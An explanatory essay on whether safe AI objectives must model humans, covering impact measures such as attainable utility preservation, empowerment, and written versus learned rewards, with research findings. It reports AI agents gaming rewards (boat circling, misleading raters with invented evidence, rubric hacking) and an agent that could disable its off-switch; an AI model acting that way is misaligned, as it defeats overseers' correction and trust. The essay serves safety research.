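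The framework's definitions partly answer this objection, because Dalrymple and colleagues promise a guarantee only relative to the world model. The model also doesn't have to predict everything, because it can include uncertainty. A proof about the dosing system, for example, could cover every removal time from 8 to 16 hours. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using models they know to be imperfect.

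This reply works when people can agree on a range that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. For drug levels they often can, because researchers can measure the blood of thousands of patients. The reply is less convincing for a system that negotiates or gives advice. A range wide enough to include every way people might respond to a persuasive message would allow almost any outcome, so the verifier could not prove anything. The designers would need a detailed model of people to narrow the range. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for the tasks that require the most human modelling.

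Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, took up the approach in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched under Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The plan also included research into how groups of people should decide which specifications are acceptable. It deliberately relies on people for those decisions, and a better verifier would not reduce that need.

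### How far mathematics is a counterexample

If a proof counts as useful, mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that every useful objective needs a model of humans, because the kernel that checks the proof doesn't predict anyone's approval. The objective still depends on information from humans, which in problem 124 was the choice of problem and a few conditions, one of which separated a research problem from an exercise. This information was short enough to fit in a table, but finding the mistake required people who knew what Erdős had written elsewhere.

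A rule for choosing which theorems to prove is harder to write down. Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae. Several mathematicians suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions. OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this. If the mathematicians are right, a person no longer has to choose the problem. The kernel can check those results as well as any others, but it cannot rank them. A reward for theorems that mathematicians find interesting would have to include a prediction of what interests them.

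A theorem can also be useful to people who don't care about mathematics. *Thoughts on Human Models* asks how a system that had mastered theorem proving could lead to a better future, and the dosing system is one possible answer. The proof that the drug stays below 4.5 milligrams per litre can be as certain as the proof of problem 124. But it protects a patient only if someone has measured how fast that patient's kidneys work and allowed for a forgotten dose.

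## Setting safety limits that mention no human preference

The designers of the dosing system had to define what counted as a death from the drug and decide how many deaths were acceptable. Some researchers hope to avoid such decisions with a limit that fits any task and mentions no particular harm, such as "don't change the world more than the job requires". Such a limit is a safety property, because it rules out harmful behaviour without specifying the useful work. If it needed no information about people, designers could leave that information out of at least the safety part of an objective.

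### Four lights and a nuclear war

Armstrong's argument against this hope starts with an AI system that has only four outputs. The first turns on a green light, the second a red one and the fourth a blue one. The developers call the system low-impact, but they can't remember whether the third output turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

Everyone would agree that the system is low-impact if the third output is a light, but not if it is a war. Armstrong asks what a formal definition of low impact needs in order to match that judgment. He imagines a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) that is worth 100 if no yellow light comes on in the room for an hour, and an astronomically large negative number if one does. Under this function, the war changes nothing and the yellow light is a catastrophe, so no system can be low-impact under every possible utility function.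 Someone has to exclude the yellow-light function, and the reason to exclude it is that people don't care that much about yellow lights.

The function is contrived, but Armstrong also gives a less artificial example. Under a utility function that captured human values but heavily discounted the future, any delay in improving the world would be a disaster, so a cautious system that waits would have an enormous impact. Physics doesn't settle which effects count either, because every action is irreversible in some respect and its effects spread outwards at up to the speed of light. A robot that crosses a room without touching the vase still stirs the air into a pattern that nobody can restore. The instruction to "keep everything else the same" therefore has meaning only after someone has decided that vases count and air currents don't.

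Armstrong concedes that deciding which changes matter is strictly easier than specifying all human values. People of almost every political and moral outlook would tell a robot to spare the vase and ignore the air currents, so one short list of changes that matter could serve designers who agree on little else. But he doesn't think the list is a detail to add at the end. In his experience, colleagues accept the formal argument but consider it unimportant, while his own attempts to define low impact have mostly failed at this step. He expects the same trouble with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown.

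Shah questioned this in comments. He agreed that designers need such a definition if they want less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the first try, and that it would then be much harder than the rest of the problem. He had similar doubts about impact measures, but not about corrigibility. He suspected that Armstrong was considering every possible utility function, while he was thinking of the "natural" things an agent might want. Many problems provably have no method that works in every case, yet people still solve most of the cases they meet. Shah's example was research on programming languages. No program can always decide whether any given program will ever stop, for instance, but programmers have tools that settle the question for a lot of ordinary code. Similarly, a system that divides the world into sensible categories would probably not consider a hatred of yellow lights.

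Armstrong replied that this was his point. Anyone who calls a goal unreasonable relies on some definition of "reasonable", and designers have to supply at least part of it. Shah answered that designers could reason about that definition informally and still be justified in expecting good outcomes, though not with one-in-a-billion confidence.

The two agree that something must exclude the yellow-light function but disagree about whether anyone has to write the exclusion down. If nobody does, it depends on the categories the system has learned. Some of these could come from physics alone. A vase keeps its shape for years and an air current for seconds, so a system could learn to treat the vase as an object without knowing anything about people. But nothing in physics would lead it to protect a wedding ring more carefully than a brass washer.

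### Attainable utility preservation

Another commenter objected that Armstrong was measuring the wrong thing. His argument is about changes in utility, but a designer could instead limit changes in attainable utility, which is how well an agent could still do at a goal if it tried. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this idea into an objective called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers supply a task reward R and n auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. For taking action a in situation s, the agent receives

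R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the best it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The sum runs over all n goals, and λ sets how much the agent loses for each unit of change.

Suppose a factory robot gets 1 point for delivering a part, minus a penalty of λ times the average change in its scores on three auxiliary goals. If it stood still, it could score 10 on each goal. A shortcut would knock over a machine and lower those scores to 4, 7 and 10, an average change of 3. A detour would lower each to 9.9, an average change of 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points, the detour earns 0.95 and standing still earns 0, so the robot takes the detour. With λ above 10, the detour also scores below 0, so the robot stands still.

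The auxiliary goals can be random because, as Turner and colleagues argue, an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. If a robot spills paint, every job that needs a clean floor becomes harder, including the one its designers wanted but described badly. They tested this in five tiny grid worlds, defining each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. In one world, the agent could reach its target faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. Five random goals, none of them about crates, were enough to make the agent take a longer route instead.

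AUP doesn't refute Armstrong's argument, but it weakens his example. Suppose the designers use 30 goals, each scored from 0 to 1, and one is the yellow-light function. Turning on the light lowers the score on that goal by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, an average change of about 0.03. A nuclear war that lowers the agent's score by 0.5 on each of the other 29 goals produces an average change of about 0.48. The light is the smaller change because the common scale stops one extreme goal from outweighing the rest. But the designers chose both that scale and where to draw the goals from. If all 30 goals were about the colours of lamps, the war could again count as a small change.

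### One random goal in SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP in worlds with only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of test environments, noted that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried it in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Depending on the task, it earns points for making grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. It earns nothing for green cells, and many green patterns are fragile. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent, but they never gave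 the agent this measure.

The researchers used one auxiliary goal and didn't choose what it represented. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress each screen the agent had seen into a single number, which became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how high it could raise that number from different situations. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the AUP reward while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers compared it with an agent trained on the task reward alone, using a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

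| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Make grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

These results were surprisingly good for a goal that nobody had designed, but they varied a lot. When the researchers reran the first task to test different settings, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 27.8 per cent before. They also tried an auxiliary goal that was a random formula applied to the screen, without the compression network. In the last task, it did about as well on reward as the original goal and cut side effects by 48 per cent, but it achieved little in most of the others. An auxiliary goal therefore doesn't have to contain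 information about what people want, but it seems to help if it reflects some structure in the environment.

A cruder penalty for any cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random yellow cells. But the agent earned less reward under this penalty, and usually none when yellow cells appeared at random, because it was penalised for changes it hadn't caused. AUP penalised the agent only slightly for pushing crates, since the agent could push them back.

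Later work has mostly kept the form of the AUP objective but added more human information. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the random goals with scoring functions that people choose, and adjust λ automatically to keep violations near a rate that people set. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm from the expected outcome, measuring harm against a reference action such as an existing treatment. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't observe everything. He suggests that the penalty could protect, for example, a working off-switch and a power supply. His proofs don't depend on these examples, but someone who picks an off-switch over a random number has a human purpose in mind.

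### What the designers still choose

Even with random auxiliary goals, people make at least four choices that affect what an AUP agent does:

- the task reward, which in SafeLife decided that grey cells were worth making;
- λ, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be;
- the baseline, meaning the situation against which the agent measures change;
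- the features that describe a state, which determine what the auxiliary goals can respond to.

In SafeLife, the agent became more conservative when the penalty weight λ rose to 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the earlier grid worlds, the penalty was divided by the agent's total ability on the auxiliary goals. Reaching the target ended the episode and removed all of that ability, so the divided penalty was exactly 1 and the agent earned 1 − λ. If λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. No formula gives the right value of λ, because it depends on how much useful work people will give up for caution.

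Each choice of baseline makes a different assumption about what people want left alone. Turner and colleagues considered three. An agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalised when the hands of a clock move. An agent that compares it with a world in which it had never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then smash it, because the vase would have been destroyed without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which also allows for people responding to what the agent has done so far. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that judges an agent's performance against that of an agent that hands every decision to a person. To calculate that baseline, a designer has to estimate what the person would do.

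Designers also disagree about whether to penalise positive changes as well as negative ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step baseline as AUP but penalises only negative changes. This seems reasonable, since few people would object to a robot that leaves them better off. AUP penalises gains as well because the abilities it measures belong to the agent. An agent about to be shut down can raise its score on almost every auxiliary goal by hiding in the factory, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

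Penalising gains wasn't enough in the test with an off-switch, where the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it shut down. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, discounted so that staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch on the first step is worth 250. Doing nothing on that step is still worth 249, because the agent can disable the switch on the second. The measured change is therefore only 1, although the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 250. Turner and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate several steps of inaction, which requires a model of its surroundings. They knew to look for this failure because they knew people want to be able to turn a machine off.

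The choice of features comes closest to Armstrong's concern, since he warned that a definition of what matters can hide in a model's assumptions. Another grid world contained a person who paced back and forth, and the researchers counted bumping into that person as a side effect. Random goals could depend on what happened to the person because the description of each state included them. If the designers had recorded only the agent, the walls and the target, no random goal could have depended on the person at all.

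### Keeping options open for people

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's own abilities, so it benefits people only if their abilities happen to depend on the same things. An empowerment objective protects people's options directly, without modelling what they prefer. This seems to offer more than AUP, because an assistant that gives someone more options is useful as well as safe.

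A safety measure based on reachability can miss an assistant taking control away from a person. Suppose an assistant takes over the joystick of someone's wheelchair but still drives them to every room in the house. The measure shows no loss because every room is still reachable, but the person's own movements no longer affect where they go. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes this argument for measuring how much a person's actions influence what happens next.

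The same work shows that protecting one person's influence can reduce someone else's. The researchers placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, with boxes that could block the way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers counted the grids in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

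| What the assistant could do | Bystander worse off: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander worse off: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. Goal inference harmed the bystander most when the assistant could freeze people. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to serve. The assistant that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

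The right-hand column is useful to anyone who wants to avoid modelling preferences, because in the two lower rows the assistant that modelled the user's goal harmed the bystander significantly more often. In the two upper rows the difference could be chance. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped in about half of the problem cases, but the user then earned significantly less reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight and noted that nothing in the environment determines the correct weights. Choosing them requires a judgement about whose options matter more.

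*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often write a long block of code that starts well and then goes in a direction the programmer didn't want. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. They used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs that people had written, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the model gives the next four pieces of text probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

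In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, but unlike the grid experiments, it could test usefulness to real people. The assistant's training used no human ratings, and it did not infer what a programmer wanted.

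Its objective still depended on a model of humans, because the language model was trained to predict what a programmer would type next, using only text that people had written. This model of the programmer is less worrying than a model of approval, since knowing that a programmer will close a bracket is little help in deceiving them. But it is learned and stored in a network's parameters, so readers can't check it as they can check a limit of 500 metres.

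Heitzig and Potham specify more of their objective, but Armstrong's problem returns when they count the goals a person could attain. Their formula treats all possible goals alike, so the total depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose a list contains 1,000 goals for the colour of a lamp and 24 for places a person could walk to, and the person is sure to attain any of them. That person has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of power. Losing the lamp would reduce this by about 5.4 bits, while losing the ability to walk would reduce it by only 0.03. Nobody would accept this list, for the same reason they would reject the yellow-light function. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could derive the list from the general human goals that large language models have learned about. This would probably remove the lamp problem, but it would use information learned from people.

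### Safety without usefulness

In a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant listed several lines of research that don't rely on human models, including impact measures, safely interruptible agents and some kinds of system that only answer questions. Shah claimed that such proposals secure only safety, and that the resulting systems would have to model humans to be useful. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he expected a limit on how useful they could be.

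The first part of this claim is well supported. If the task reward in the AUP formula is 0, an agent gets 0 for doing nothing and can't do better, just as the dosing system could meet its specification by never prescribing the drug. *RLVP* (2026) reports this effect in training. Agents that received a penalty but no reward for the outcome never succeeded at the task in any repeated run, while those without the penalty kept making progress.

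Work on corrigibility follows the same pattern. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) can make an agent with any goal accept updates to that goal, so the useful goal has to come from elsewhere. Nayebi ranks obedience, access to the off-switch, truthfulness and low impact above the ordinary task reward. He also proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people, and vice versa. His design guarantees a benefit only by assuming that a person will switch the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than good, which requires that person to know what counts as harm.

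Empowerment is the main exception to the first part of Shah's claim, because a single objective is meant to make a system both safe and useful. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes without a separate rule for each, and the programmers in the coding study found their assistant useful. But both methods need a model of how people behave, so they support the second part of the claim.

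An AI's task reward and safety penalty don't always need to model people. The SafeLife agent's task reward counted coloured cells, and its safety penalty came from a random goal. Neither predicted what a person would do or approve of. Similarly, a laboratory robot could be rewarded for accurate protein measurements, while an AUP penalty discouraged it from breaking the equipment. The designers would have to choose the task, the penalty weight λ, the baseline and the features, but they could write all of these down. Nobody has shown how to write a task reward for marketing or personal advice without modelling people.

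A robot with this objective would still not protect the technician enough. It would avoid spilling acid on the centrifuge because it might need the centrifuge later, and it would avoid injuring the technician only to the extent that the injury changed what the robot could do. The designers can partly fix this by adding an auxiliary goal that the technician stays uninjured. That goal is a human preference, but it takes one line to write, and as Armstrong expected, hardly anyone would dispute it.

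## Deciding between written and learned human input

The laboratory robot's designers could write down the goal that the technician stays uninjured, or they could show people recordings of the robot at work, ask how safely it behaves around her, and train a model to predict their ratings. Both methods put a human preference into the objective, so someone who thinks that avoiding human models only moves them elsewhere may see no difference. The usual reply is that written input is safer because it contains little beyond what people wrote, and they can read it before training and find its mistakes. They can also still use their own judgement to check the result, because it wasn't used in training.

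Learned human input can contain far more information than a written walking limit, which takes only a few bits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on human choices. Raters picked the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times. Those choices could contain up to 120,000 bits, and nobody can list what information those bits represent.

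Mistakes are also harder to find in ratings than in written rewards. OpenAI asked raters to choose accurate, useful summaries and didn't mention copying. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time when it summarised news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons for the posts and 84 per cent for the articles. For the posts, they slightly preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences. The researchers suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that was quick, and say they failed to detect this during training. Anyone who read a written reward of 1 point per copied sentence would have seen the mistake. But people have to read written rewards carefully, since the driving rewards passed peer review despite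 their flaws.

### What an approved plan is worth

Kumar and Garrabrant care most about keeping human judgement available for checking an AI system's work. They imagine testing a transit-planning system on invented cities before using it on a real one. Its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements, and the reviewers must decide how much that should reassure them.

Suppose the system has produced 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good, and an engineer approves 90 of the good ones. If she also approves 5 per cent of the 900 bad plans, that adds 45 bad plans to the approved pile. The chance that an approved plan is good is then

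90 / (90 + 45) = 67 per cent.

If she approves 50 per cent of the bad plans, it is

90 / (90 + 450) = 17 per cent.

Even if the engineer is equally careful in both cases, the second system sends her more convincing bad plans. A system trained on travel times and building costs isn't rewarded for making plans look good, so its bad plans will often have faults that she can see. When the reward comes from a model of her approval, a bad plan that she would approve scores as well as a good one, and training makes such plans more common. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The student's score goes up, but it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

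A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently approves 90 per cent of good plans and 5 per cent of bad ones, a plan that both approve is good 97 per cent of the time. But if both approve the same bad plans, the second approval adds nothing. A reward model trained on many raters learns what they all tend to approve, so a plan that exploits the model's errors may well get past a new reviewer too.

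The calculation favours written input because it holds the share of good plans at 10 per cent. Training on approval should also raise that share, since people do recognise quality to some extent. If the share rose to 50 per cent while half of the bad plans still looked good, an approved plan would be good 64 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the first case. Designers who use learned input are therefore relying on the plans to improve by more than the check gets worse. They would find it hard to tell whether this had happened, because the engineer would approve 70 per cent of all plans if half were good and 54 per cent if only a tenth were, and either figure could look like success.

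Written input doesn't make the check fully independent either. If designers keep revising an objective until they like the results, the objective partly reflects what they approve of. The system may also have learned about people from its training data, which has to be tested separately.

### A reversed sign

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs, and gave the toy example of an objective with the wrong sign. Later that year, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported a real case. Raters were choosing the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a book, and were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug introduced during a code reorganisation reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that controls how far the model drifts from ordinary language,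 so the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the process, as workers on a Toyota production line can.

The result was so bad because the reward contained detailed information about what people dislike. A chess program with a reversed reward would only try to lose. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's case for keeping human information out of objectives, but it is weaker evidence that written input is safer than learned input. A hand-written driving reward with its sign reversed would give the car points for crashing. OpenAI's mistake was also in the code, which people can read, and not in the ratings. In both cases, a simple test before training would probably have caught the error. An engineer could score a safe arrival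 and a crash, or a cheerful sentence and an obscene one, and see which scored higher.

### Faults that people recognise but don't foresee

The main argument for learned input is that people leave things out of written objectives. Someone writing a rule against a fault has to think of the fault in advance, but a rater only has to notice it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an AI agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* that got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Anyone watching would have known that the designers didn't want this, but they couldn't have told from the score alone.

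Ratings can also convey a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula. OpenAI's researchers used 5,000 human choices to train GPT-2 to write happier continuations, which raters preferred to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons. For vividly descriptive continuations, the figure was 86 per cent. The researchers also trained a model to write happier continuations using rewards from a program that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 per cent of the time, presumably because happy scenes in novels have little in common with positive product reviews.

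Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and argues that fixed objectives are themselves the danger. A system that is certain of its objective has no reason to let people correct it. He wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning from what people do. This is a good argument against treating any written objective as final, but it applies equally to a reward model that engineers train once and then freeze. Written input also doesn't have to be final. The robot that avoided lava, for example, treated its written reward as evidence of what its author wanted.

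### Telling goals from mistakes

Learning from people requires a way to distinguish what they want from what they do by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a "planner" p, which turns goals into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R, so watching someone can't rule out any goal.

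Suppose a man carries an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones. At least four explanations fit.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | He takes the best action for his goal | Offer him an umbrella |
| To get wet | He takes the worst action for his goal | Hide the umbrella |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed habit | Anything |
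| To carry an umbrella on wet days, for its own sake | He takes the best action for his goal | Keep his routine going |

The second explanation reverses both the goal and the way he pursues it, so the two changes cancel out. All four explanations predict the same behaviour every day, in any weather, so a machine can't choose between them by watching him longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this kind of problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation barely lengthens it, so the explanation that the man wants to get wet is about as simple as the one that he wants to stay dry. The last two explanations are simpler than a realistic account of a person, because they only need to describe what he does,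 while a realistic account must also identify which of his actions are mistakes. Part of the argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one.

A machine therefore needs assumptions about people's goals or planning that nobody can deduce from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them all the time. For example, we often agree that a friend is being irrational, which we couldn't do without some shared idea of what friends generally want. The theorem doesn't rule out that a few sensible assumptions would be enough for most purposes, but someone has to supply them.

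Reward models are built on the assumption that people usually choose the answer they prefer. The formula that predicts which of two answers a person will choose can multiply the gap between the answers' scores by a factor β, which sets how reliably people choose the better one. If β is 1, people usually choose the answer with the higher score. Changing β to −1 and reversing the sign of every score gives exactly the same probabilities, but now people usually choose the answer they like less. Engineers can't determine from ratings which version is right. They make β positive because they already believe the assumption, so it is written input rather than learned.

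Hardly anyone would dispute the sign of β, but the formula treats every consistent tendency in the ratings as something people want, including systematic mistakes. If raters favour confident answers, the reward model rewards confidence, whether the raters value it or are fooled by it. More ratings of the same kind would only raise the probability the model assigns to confidence being good.

Assistance games, in which a machine estimates a person's goals while helping with them, assume that the person has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) objects to this assumption, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in denying that values such as liberty and mercy share the common scale that a utility function needs. On this view, observing someone for longer would not improve the estimate, because no such function exists. Spizzirri makes the same objection to hand-written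 rewards, so it gives designers no reason to prefer one form of input to the other.

### Models that learned to convince their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against learned input. The study tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Human evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

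Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

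Wen and colleagues also measured how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, the rate that went from 5 to 50 per cent in the transit example. With the reward model made for the task, this rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

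Faults in the experiment may explain much of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

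Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed most of the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or test the other reward model. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators have limited information too.

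That reply is reasonable for some jobs. A manager who approves a 200-page report after reading only the summary is in much the same position as the reward model. But the new result is good evidence that learned input can train a model to give correct answers when the reward model has access to what makes an answer correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, and question only how much of the effect this experiment measured.

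The programming task, which Chandna and colleagues examined less closely, doesn't fit the contrast between written and learned input. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for it, so they wrote a rule that gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They based the rule on a pilot study, which showed that people often check programs with a few simple tests. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Anyone could read the rule before training, but it still made the evaluators' approval less reliable, because it rewarded programs for passing the same kind of check that the evaluators would use. A written objective keeps the audit independent only if it measures something other than what the auditors check.

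### Checklists compared with reward models

Developers increasingly use rubrics, a form of input between a formula and a collection of ratings. A rubric, or checklist, lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question. People can read each criterion, and a language model usually decides whether an answer meets it. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, if the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 7 / 10 = 0.7.

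*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares this method directly with learned rewards. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on five benchmarks of how well models follow instructions. On one of them, InFoBench, the results were:

| What supplied the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 |
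| A larger language model, without a checklist | 76.1 |
| The Skywork reward model | 82.0 |
| The ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 |
| The larger language model, with a checklist | 84.1 |

The second and last rows use the same judge, so the 8-point difference comes from having criteria to apply. Checklists were also the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. But the evidence for the title's claim is mixed. The checklists' lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench is small, and three of the five benchmarks test whether an answer meets listed requirements, which is what the checklists rewarded. On AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests, Skywork did much better than the checklists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also reports that rubrics clearly outperformed a judge that gives each answer an overall score, but that comparison is not with a reward model.

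A language model wrote all 130,000 checklists, so they contain less direct human input than the word "written" suggests. In the better of two methods, the model was given several answers of varying quality to the same question and then listed the ways an answer could fail. This method shares the main advantage of ratings, because the model can identify faults in actual answers instead of having to predict them. The researchers compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand and preferred the ones made this way in 56 per cent of cases and the ones written from the question alone in 38 per cent.

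In early experiments, the model sometimes learned to describe the answer it would give instead of giving it, which evidently satisfied the checklists. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response directly address the request. They could fix the problem with one sentence because the objective was written in words. Correcting a reward model would have meant collecting more ratings without being sure that it would learn the intended rule from them.

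### Weak graders and missing criteria

A rubric can fail because the grader applies it wrongly or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. A panel of three stronger models not used in training then checked the grader's decisions.

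On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader made few serious mistakes in medicine. In 10.3 per cent of its decisions, it accepted a criterion that most of the panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that, according to the grader, the model had most recently learned to satisfy. The whole panel rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise over time.

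The 10.3 per cent covers all of the grader's decisions, while the later figures cover only new successes, so they aren't directly comparable. But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument predicts the rise during training. The grader stayed the same while the model found more answers that it wrongly accepted. A separate medical benchmark confirmed that the answers got worse. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

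Since the criteria are written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could examine over 53,000 wrong decisions and identify the error in each. In 36 per cent, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, for example by naming only one of two required drugs. In about 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted something related to what the criterion required but different from it. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Designers could use these findings to write better criteria, for instance by splitting a requirement for two drugs into two requirements.

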